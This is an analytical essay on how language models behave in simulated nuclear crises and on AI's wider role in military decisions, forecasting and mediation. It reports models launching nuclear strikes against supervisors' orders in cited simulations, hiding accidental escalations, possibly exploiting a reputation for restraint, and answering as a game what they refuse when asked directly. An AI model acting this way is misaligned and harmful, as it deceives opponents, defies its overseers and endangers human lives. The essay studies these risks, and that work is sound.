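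Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 had built up a reputation for restraint and then exploited it, but the model may not have planned this. Nothing he quotes from its reasoning shows a plan made in earlier turns, and a model that held back until the deadline forced it to act would have produced the same record. Payne himself allows for this possibility.

Three of the 21 games reached all-out nuclear war, and the other two also involved GPT-5.2 and Gemini. In one, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning (950), and an accident turned it into an attack. In the other, Gemini chose all-out war on the fourth turn, making it the only model to do so deliberately.

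The two accidents were unlucky, but GPT-5.2's choices had created the risk of all-out war. From 725, only an accidental jump of three steps leads to all-out war, so the chance was about 2% to 5% if each size of jump was equally likely. From 950, any accidental jump is enough, so the chance was 5% to 15%. A leader who goes that high in several crises should expect one of them to end in all-out war.

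The models' behavior after accidents is more discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI would clear up misunderstandings. There were 46 accidents in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions invited the models to consider telling the other side about an accident, but none ever said that an escalation was unintended. Some planned to benefit from looking reckless. Their opponents could not see that the escalations were accidental and interpreted them as aggression. Human leaders may not always admit a mistake in a crisis either.

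### What the rules rewarded

A forum essay, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, makes the most detailed criticism of the accident rule. Accidents could only make an action more violent, and each model's totals include them. They account for every case in which GPT-5.2 reached all-out war. They may also have inflated the figures for tactical nuclear use, because a nuclear strike is only one step above a nuclear threat. According to the essay, even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in no more than 11% of its actions. This is compatible with nuclear use in 95% of games, because a game counts if it includes a single strike.

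The scoring is a bigger problem. Force gained territory and concessions lost it, with nothing in return. The two sides could not end the game by agreeing to a compromise. President Kennedy settled the Cuban missile crisis partly by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey, but the tournament allowed no such trade. Its rules also penalised leaders who threatened without acting. A threat to destroy cities gained much less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon.

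The rules also weakened deterrence against an all-out strike, because neither side had a dependable second-strike capability. Such a strike ended in mutual destruction only if both sides launched on the same turn. A side that launched alone could win before the other could retaliate, as GPT-5.2 did on turn 19.

Some of the scenarios also pushed the models towards nuclear use. In the one where Gemini deliberately launched an all-out attack, it was told that the enemy was about to strike, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini did roughly what the text recommended. Claude, given the same scenario, began by returning its forces to their starting positions, and went on to win. It reasoned that its intelligence reports had significant gaps, and that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. One would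 want the same caution from an adviser during a false alarm.

That contrast is also the best reason to take the tournament seriously, because all three models should have behaved alike if the rules alone had produced the violence. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini were threatening each other's cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond the lowest nuclear signal. The differences between models seem real, though 21 games are too few to measure them well. The overall level of violence is much harder to interpret, because no people played under the same rules and they might have been just as violent.

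Press coverage left out much of this. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that all three models appeared willing to use nuclear weapons "without reservations" in several scenarios. That description doesn't fit GPT-5.2, which kept trying to spare cities, although it still started a nuclear war.

### Advice chosen from a list

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI asked models for advice instead of setting them against each other. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. About half concern escalation in a crisis, and the others concern arms control, stopping another state from getting the bomb, and deciding whether to build one. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that could sway the answer, which gave 9,514 questions.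 Eight models answered each question five times, for about 380,000 answers.

The escalation questions offer five options: avoid escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. In one example, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of America's nuclear arsenal. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons, on the grounds that a first strike would be disproportionate and milder responses might fail to show how serious the situation was.

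Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the escalation answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, and almost all of these were threats. No model recommended actual use in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. This looks like a weak form of the nuclear taboo, since the models rarely recommended nuclear use but recommended threatening it much more often.

The models' choices varied widely by country. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan, which ranked second, and 10% for the United States. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, chose them in 55% of its answers for North Korea. Some of this variation may reflect real policy. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China cited its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

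Wording that added pressure had a smaller effect. The researchers added one sentence saying that national survival was at stake and another mentioning a strategic nuclear strike. Together, these raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no clear change.

For anyone thinking of using such a system, the inconsistency is probably the most worrying result. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked once would not know whether asking again would bring the opposite advice. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, which may account for some of the variation. But Shrivastava and colleagues had already found in 2024 that rewording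 a military crisis, or just running it again, changed models' decisions. A consistent model is also not necessarily a cautious one, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and recommended nuclear use most often.

The arms control questions were about whether a state should cooperate with an agreement to limit nuclear weapons or their spread, so the answers bear on the hope that AI would help governments agree. On average, slightly more than half of a model's answers were against cooperating, from 41% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 72% for GLM-4.7. The share was at least 60% when the state being advised was the United States, Russia or China. Yet about 99% or more of the answers for states without nuclear weapons were against building any, so in effect the advice mostly favored keeping things as they are.

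These figures probably overstate the models' opposition to arms control. Every question allowed only a yes or no answer and included an official's opinion. In the published example, the official warned that a ban on nuclear tests might help rivals. When the researchers added "none of the above" as a choice, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Most real negotiation is about conditions, so this is more encouraging than the main result. The answers are also noisy; Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, picked whichever answer was listed second 65% of the time.

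### Why the results differ so much

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so comparing its results shows how much the set-up matters. A third study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), gave GPT-5.2 and eight other models one decision, the last move of a board game against a country that had no nuclear weapons. Launching a nuclear strike destroyed the opponent and won the game, with no possibility of retaliation.

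| Set-up | What restraint cost the model | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Advice chosen from a list | Nothing | Less than 0.01% of escalation answers |
| Tournament of 21 games | Territory, and perhaps the game | 64% of its games |
| Last move against an unarmed country | The game in some versions, nothing in others | 100% of runs in English |

Part of the gap between the first two rows arises because the benchmark figure is per choice and the tournament figure is per game. In the benchmark, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 15% of the time. The average tournament game lasted about 16 turns, and a player with a 15% chance of making such a choice on each turn would do so at least once in 1 − 0.85^16 of its games, or about 93%. In the tournament, GPT-5.2 made a nuclear signal or something stronger in 93% of its games. The match is this close by luck, because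 turns in a game depend on one another and a signal can be milder than a threat. Still, the two results are broadly consistent on how readily this model threatens nuclear war.

The benchmark and tournament results do differ on nuclear use. At the benchmark's rate of less than 0.01% per turn, GPT-5.2 should have used a nuclear weapon in fewer than one tournament game in 600. The most likely reason is that restraint could lead to defeat in the tournament. A benchmark question describes a crisis once and then ends, so the model never has to respond to the results of its caution. In the tournament, it could lose territory turn after turn to an opponent that kept up the pressure, until only one move remained. Adding a sentence about national survival to a benchmark question evidently does not have the same effect. The benchmark's nuclear option could also be a full first strike, while the tournament's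 nuclear options started with a single strike on a military target.

Touchent's main finding was that language affected how often the model launched nuclear weapons. In one version of the game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and had no need to launch, but it still launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. When neither side was ahead, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese.

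To find out why, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and in 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Moral consequences and millions of lives often came up in the Japanese reasoning, although neither was in the prompt. Touchent suspects this is because Japanese texts about nuclear weapons so often recall the atomic bombings of Japan, which is plausible but untested.

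GPT-5.2 and four other models launched nearly every time in any language, so the results don't show that Japanese makes AI safe. When it was already winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs and 100% of French runs. A seemingly harmless instruction can matter just as much as the language. Telling Claude to write out its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%.

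### From games to advisers

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who design and study wargames, object to wargames without people. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026), they argue that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, so a game between models provides evidence only about models. They are right that these experiments cannot predict a war between governments run by people, but judging what AI advisers would recommend requires evidence about models.

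They also offer a good explanation for the aggression. Models learn from what people have published, and the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials voice their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn the threats but not the private doubts. If this is correct, AI advisers may share a bias that experienced officials know to correct for, and strategists could help a little by writing more about how to back down and how to live with defeat.

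Another objection is that the models are only playing a role. Several refused when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but answered when the question was a move in a board game. They may treat an invented crisis as fiction, where launching the missiles harms no one and makes a better story. The objection has merit, but it doesn't make the models much safer to use, because military staffs regularly rehearse wars as games and an officer who gets a refusal can rephrase the question.

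The models' aggression seems to be adjustable. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulated 14-day crisis in which two simple changes, needing little technical skill, showed early promise in curbing escalation. The study tested only one small model that had no safety training. But if a few lines of instruction can make a model less aggressive, a few others can presumably make it more aggressive, so a government that wants a tougher adviser will be able to get one.

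Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, is concerned about models that advise human strategists, though he accepts that nobody is giving ChatGPT the nuclear codes. Such a model could do harm without recommending a nuclear strike, for example by omitting concessions from its advice or by mistaking an opponent's accident for a deliberate act. The benchmark suggests precautions such as asking the same question several times and changing the order of the options. It would also make sense to test any system under a deadline and from a losing position, since GPT-5.2's behavior changed most under those conditions. None of these experiments shows whether a human leader would follow a model's advice.

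Newer models do not seem consistently more restrained. In Touchent's game, when playing in English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when it was level or ahead, but launched in 90% of runs when it was losing. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched every time unless it was already winning. Both are more recent than the tournament's models, although their developers had replaced them by December 2026. Neither Touchent nor Jensen and colleagues repeated the long contest between two armed opponents, so their results do not show whether later models would play it differently.

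These results can't be read as a forecast of AGI, because a deadline, a country's name or a change of language was enough to change the models' behaviour greatly, and a system with different training could behave in almost any of the ways they did. Greater ability should reduce plain errors of judgement, such as Gemini's prediction on turn 19, but it may have less effect on what a system is willing to do to win. Fujimoto and Benz describe other simulations in which better reasoning did not reduce the danger and models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders.

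Even with a cautious AGI, rival governments would face the verification problem that Lin describes. If each relies on its own system in a crisis, neither can check in advance what the other's system will recommend.

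## Experiments on whether AI improves human judgement and agreement

In most arguments that AGI would prevent catastrophe, people stay in charge and AI helps them make better decisions. This can fail if people follow wrong advice (automation bias) or ignore correct advice (algorithm aversion).

### Who follows a machine's bad advice

Automation bias is largely a way of saving effort. Checking a machine's answer means redoing some of the work the machine was supposed to save, so people in a hurry accept the answer without checking it. They may act on a false alarm, or fail to act on a real danger because no alarm sounded.

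Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

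People with a modest amount of knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer most often after hearing from the AI, at an estimated rate of 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Many nuclear specialists may also know only a little about AI. Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he and many of his colleagues cannot keep up with an AI specialist in a conversation about what AI can do for their field.

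However, these rates don't show how often people were wrong to defer to the AI. Participants identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so accepting a second opinion may have been sensible. People who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for people with perfect scores.

A follow-up measured the mistakes directly. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after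 adjustment for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. (The study's headline figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they appear to include rounds in which the AI was right.)

This suggests that training might halve the problem, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that the training caused the difference. The public took the test three years earlier, when far fewer people had used AI chatbots, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. No one in the study faced the pressure of a real attack.

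The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably far too high, because it counts everyone who kept their answer after correct advice. The number of rounds in the data suggests that this includes people whose first answer was already right.

More capable AI could make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an AI misreads one signal in 100 and its operators miss a tenth of its mistakes. One signal in 1,000 then leads to an error. If a better AI misreads only one signal in 1,000, but its operators trust it so much that they miss every mistake, the error rate is the same. An even more accurate AI would lower the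 error rate, but human checks would add nothing if operators still missed every mistake.

### Experts with an AI weapon

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has put experts into more realistic crises. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) used one of these games to compare people with language models. The 214 human players had military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and worked in 48 teams. They advised the US president during a standoff with Chinese vessels near Taiwan and set rules for using a new AI weapon.

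The researchers told some teams that the weapon was very accurate and others that it was less accurate, and they varied how well its crew was trained. Neither had a detectable effect on the teams' choices. In the scenario, the weapon then misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. The teams' next decisions did depend on whether China escalated or held back.

Forty-eight teams are too few to show that experts ignore whether a machine works, which would be worrying if true. With about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, a gap of less than about 28 percentage points in how often they chose an option could easily be chance.

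Players may also have been cautious whatever the researchers told them. The journalist Joshua Keating played a Chinese military leader in one of Schneider's games, which he describes in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). After learning that its AI defence system had been 95% accurate in tests, his group turned it on but required a human order before it could fire. Every other group also kept a person in control, however dangerous the crisis became. In the script, the system malfunctioned and killed American troops anyway. The players were less eager to hand decisions to machines than many people fear, but requiring human approval does not protect people if the system can fire without it.

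Experts have been less cautious when technology offered them an advantage over an enemy's nuclear forces. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes earlier games by Schneider and two colleagues in which some groups had a secret way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system. Many used it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups that had it launched a nuclear attack. The games did not involve AI, but AI could give a government the same kind of advantage.

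### Machines that make threats believable

A government might want a machine to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons because the machine lacks human judgement. Carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power would be close to suicide, so the other side may not believe the threat. The threat is more believable if a leader has handed the decision to a computer. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared this commitment to a game of chicken in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the car.

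Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether this would work on the British. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks Russian forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect such an attack.

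Among 800 members of the public, automation raised the average estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out its threat by about 12 percentage points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed defying Russia from 11% to 20%. A second study of about 1,060 people described the automation in weaker terms. Participants again found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

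The researchers then tested 117 members of Parliament. The MPs put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39% in both versions of the scenario, yet they were 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Perhaps they felt less sure of their estimate when nobody could bargain with the machine, or thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects modest and the results inconsistent. They also note that a real government would have to convince its enemies that such a system existed, whereas their scenario stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed it.

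Even a modest advantage could tempt a government that is losing a war. The MPs put the chance that the automated system would launch by mistake at 28%, even if NATO never attacked. Schwartz and Horowitz list the United States, Britain, France and China as having committed to limiting automation in nuclear command, but they do not list Russia, which inherited Perimetr. A more intelligent machine would not solve this problem, because one wise enough not to launch would be useless for making the threat.

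### Forecasting contests and rare wars

AI's strongest results so far are in forecasting. The website Metaculus runs a regular contest, the Metaculus Cup, open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that an AI system was in first place on 20 August 2026, with two people behind it. When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, according to the news agency AFP. No AI had won before. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own AI systems came 37th in the summer of 2025.

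Metaculus also compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in the spring of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores in that comparison date from July 2024 and come from people who worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to Wilson's comparison, in which the professionals and the machines forecast in the same season.

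A government can therefore probably get forecasts about as good as the best human ones on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether a company will apply to sell shares by a certain date. There are many such questions, and their answers arrive within months, so forecasters can be compared on the same ones. That comparison is the only useful test because, as *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains, a high success rate means little by itself, since anyone can predict that the sun will rise tomorrow.

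Forecasts of nuclear war can be checked against almost no outcomes. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance at 1% and another at 0.2%. The probability of eighty years without a nuclear war would be 45% if the first forecaster is right and 85% if the second is. The record since 1945 therefore favours the lower figure by less than two to one. Yet lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.2% lengthened the best wait in Binder's model from one year to 16.

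Warning of a particular war is harder still. If the chance of war is 1% a year, a war begins in about one week in 5,000. An AI that gave warning before 99% of wars and raised a false alarm in only 1% of ordinary weeks would still produce about 50 false alarms for every correct one. A government could provoke the war it feared by mobilising each time, but it would gain nothing from the alarms if it learned to ignore them.

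Governments also try to hide their plans for war, while carmakers have little reason to mislead forecasters about deliveries. A leader in a crisis mostly wants to know what would happen after each possible decision, but only the forecast for the decision the leader makes can be checked. AI could be more useful for predicting smaller events that happen fairly often, such as whether a country will call up its reserves by a certain date. Researchers could check those forecasts, and leaders could learn how far to trust them.

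### An AI mediator

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the best-known experiment on AI and agreement. They built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it on 5,734 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how strongly each member would endorse them. The members criticised the most promising draft, and the system revised it in response.

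*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and that the AI's statements included minority views as well as the majority's. Groups often moved closer together afterwards. The AI's lead was small, however, since 50% would mean no preference.

An AI mediator's bigger advantage is scale. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that it can combine hundreds or thousands of opinions, far more than a human mediator can, although people still need time to read and respond. That could help a government route a power line that thousands of residents dislike. It would matter much less in talks between nine nuclear states, which already have many diplomats.

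Agreement on a statement can also be shallow. Tessler and colleagues' follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they do not believe it. The declaration against nuclear war that Trump, Putin and Xi made in Shenzhen is common ground of this kind, and it left their dispute over warheads unresolved. The follow-up argues that a mediator could still help by showing exactly where people disagree before they vote or negotiate.

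*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine also does not teach participants about the subject. It looks for agreement among people who are supposed to be informed already. If two governments have mistaken beliefs about each other's weapons, it might help them write a false statement that both accept.

### Persuasion for good and ill

Researchers have also used AI to change people's minds. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a language model. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Similar conversations might correct false beliefs about the climate. But this would not necessarily make people willing to pay a fuel tax, since many who oppose such taxes already accept the science.

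AI can also use the same ability to mislead people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An oil company could use those methods as easily as a climate campaign could.

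False information is especially dangerous in a crisis. When India and Pakistan fought in 2025, misinformation, some of it made with AI, flooded social media in both countries. Keating writes that it made the battlefield harder to understand and pushed both sides towards more aggressive positions. Nobody can say how much of this was due to AI, because people spread false reports in wartime long before AI existed.

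### From volunteers to rival governments

The volunteers who used the Habermas Machine had little reason to lie to it, and they gave up nothing by endorsing a statement. Governments often gain by pretending to be less willing to compromise than they are. If both sides do this, a mediator that relies on what they tell it may find no acceptable deal even when one exists.

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mediator can fully solve this problem. Suppose a seller privately knows the lowest price they would accept, a buyer privately knows the highest price they would pay, and each figure is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A sale would benefit both of them half the time. But each can gain by misstating their figure, and if nobody subsidises the deal or forces them to take part, even the procedure that produces the greatest total benefit leads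 to a sale only 28% of the time.

Greater intelligence cannot remove that limit, because the limit comes from what each side has reason to reveal. An AI could get around it by finding the secret figures itself, perhaps from intercepted messages, but few governments would accept a mediator that spied on them. They would also worry about who built it. China would be reluctant to accept an American system, as would the United States a Chinese one.

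Even an honest bargain may fail if neither side trusts the other to keep it, and good drafting does little to create that trust. The mediation experiments are more likely to apply to negotiations between states when both sides want nearly the same thing, such as a rule to stop their warships from colliding. For warheads, the experiments do little to weaken Johnstone's argument that the obstacle is agreement.

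A better experiment would give opposing teams of experienced negotiators secret limits on what they could accept, real money to lose and a chance to break the deal afterwards. Researchers could then compare how many agreements survived with an AI mediator and with a professional diplomat.

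## False alarms and military use of AI

Armed forces have used computers to watch for nuclear attack for more than sixty years, and they have sometimes been wrong. Officers on duty during the false alarms of the Cold War thought they might be seeing the start of a nuclear war, whereas volunteers in an experiment lose nothing by accepting a machine's bad advice.

### Two Cold War alarms

On 9 November 1979, a training tape that simulated a full-scale war fed data into the live warning system, and screens at the Pentagon and the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on higher alert, fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers then checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, none of which had detected a launch, and within about six minutes they decided there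 was no attack.

AI connected straight to the satellites and radars, which were working properly, might have noticed the mismatch sooner than the officers did.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had to judge whether the warning was real, and he told his superiors it was false. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew the system was new and had faults, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the glow of rocket engines.

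Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and Soviet leaders might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack. The claim that he alone prevented a war is therefore an exaggeration, though he did spare them from having to decide whether to retaliate.

In 1979 the officers had a second source of information, independent of the faulty computer. Petrov could not wait for one, so he relied on what he knew about strategy and the warning system. A modern AI system could have both kinds of knowledge. But his main argument would have failed against an enemy who opened with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership, and he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. A well-calibrated AI with the same evidence might also have reported 50%, which would not have helped a leader much.

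Most false alarms were far less dramatic. A 1980 US Senate report counted roughly 150 false signs of attack in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to evaluate, or about two a week. AI that filtered out nine-tenths of them would leave about ten a year. That would be an improvement, but when a convincing false alarm got through, officers would have had much less practice at doubting the system.

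### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

The best-known AI case is from spring 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable, according to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026).

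American forces prepared to intercept the ship. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of them and another source said aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation. They called off the boarding after finding that AI had helped produce the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

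CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the source of the manifest intelligence, did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

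One of the four sources claimed that the report "almost started a war," and headlines soon repeated this as a fact about AI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further and writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. The boarding that the sources describe did not happen. Even if it had, a nuclear war would have required China to respond with force and both governments to keep escalating.

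An older case suggests they might not have. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship for weeks, and inspectors in a Saudi port then found none aboard. China was furious but did not fight. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than an inspection China had agreed to, though nobody can say how much more.

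The Yinhe affair also shows that governments could make this kind of mistake long before chatbots existed. AI's particular contribution in 2026 was probably to make a weak finding look strong. Unlike Petrov, who knew that his warning came from a flawed machine, the officers who read the report on the ship apparently did not know that a machine had identified its cargo.

### AI in the American armed forces

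The US military is adopting AI quickly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy for an "AI-first" force, in which AI would support decisions from campaign planning to strikes (Schuler 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). The strategy aims to give leading AI models to all three million of the department's military and civilian staff, at every classification level, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials argue that the United States must not fall behind China.

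The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable. But Schuler notes that organisations use different systems and safety procedures, and that there is no single standard for verifying what AI produces. The report on the ship seems to have failed the traceability requirement, since officials had to investigate to learn where its main claim came from.

Some officers want AI to do more than find and sort information. Futurism quotes an account of senior commanders who want a system that could use all the results of a wargame to help them in a crisis. This is worrying, given how much the models' advice varied in simulated crises.

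The American military also used AI in the Iran war to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which greatly shortened the work, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Press reports say that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military missed a note saying that the site was a school.

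The note suggests that the mistake was avoidable, but it does not show how much the software was to blame. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran one of the Pentagon's first large AI projects, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had declined over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. If he is right, AI began producing more targets when fewer people knew how to check them.

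In September, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate the school strike and the ship report, and to look for similar undisclosed failures. The Indian news agency IANS notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure (*Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). The senators also want standards strict enough that no circulated intelligence report contains an AI-generated error, which no agency has ever achieved with human errors. A requirement to mark AI-generated claims and verify them before anyone uses force based on them would be easier to meet, and would probably have caught the mistake about the ship much earlier.

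Other countries and groups are also adopting these tools. Schuler reports that Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked user who had used its Claude models to build a system for tracking American naval forces from public information.

### When the information is accurate

Better checking would not remove every danger. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that ordinary human fallibility may be enough if AI amplifies it. An AI system could supply warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can digest them, and some would be false or lack context. It would not have to launch a weapon or recommend a strike. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly argues that AI may make people more likely to start a nuclear war, even though governments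 are unlikely to hand launch decisions to machines.

In one example, AI correctly detects that an enemy's mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official thinks the enemy may be preparing to attack. Knowing where the launchers are does not help the official work out why they are moving.

The psychologist Paul Slovic is best known for his work on "psychic numbing", the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. He and Lin describe a survey experiment in which American adults read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a large city would end the war sooner and save American troops. Among participants told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% supported it, compared with 27.6% of those told it would kill 2 million.

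Later in the study, participants saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1%, but the share who chose either strike rose to 40%. The larger strike had apparently made the smaller one look moderate. An AI adviser could have the same effect by adding an extreme option to the list, without giving any false information.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) also found that people who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected deaths of American troops rose. So an AI forecast of heavy losses might make a leader more willing to use nuclear weapons, even if the forecast was wrong.

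These experiments did not involve AI, and the participants were members of the public rather than presidents or generals. Slovic and Lin also refer to the experiments as their own, so their essay is not independent support for them. The results do show a weakness that AI could make worse. They also suggest a use for AI. People judged the deadlier strike quite differently once they had something to compare it with, so software could be required to show every nuclear option beside a negotiated settlement, though the survey did not test that comparison.

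### Why successes are hard to find

There seems to be no public case of an AI system stopping a nuclear false alarm or calming a military crisis. Agahi lists several ways it might. One is software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to assess whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. So far, the uses on the list are plans and possibilities.

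The lack of recorded successes is weak evidence against AI, because successes would be very hard to observe. If software correctly discards a false missile track, no alarm sounds and journalists don't hear about it. To count it as a disaster averted, someone would also have to show that officers would otherwise have believed the track. Governments have reason to keep successes secret too, because details of how well a warning system works would help an enemy deceive it.

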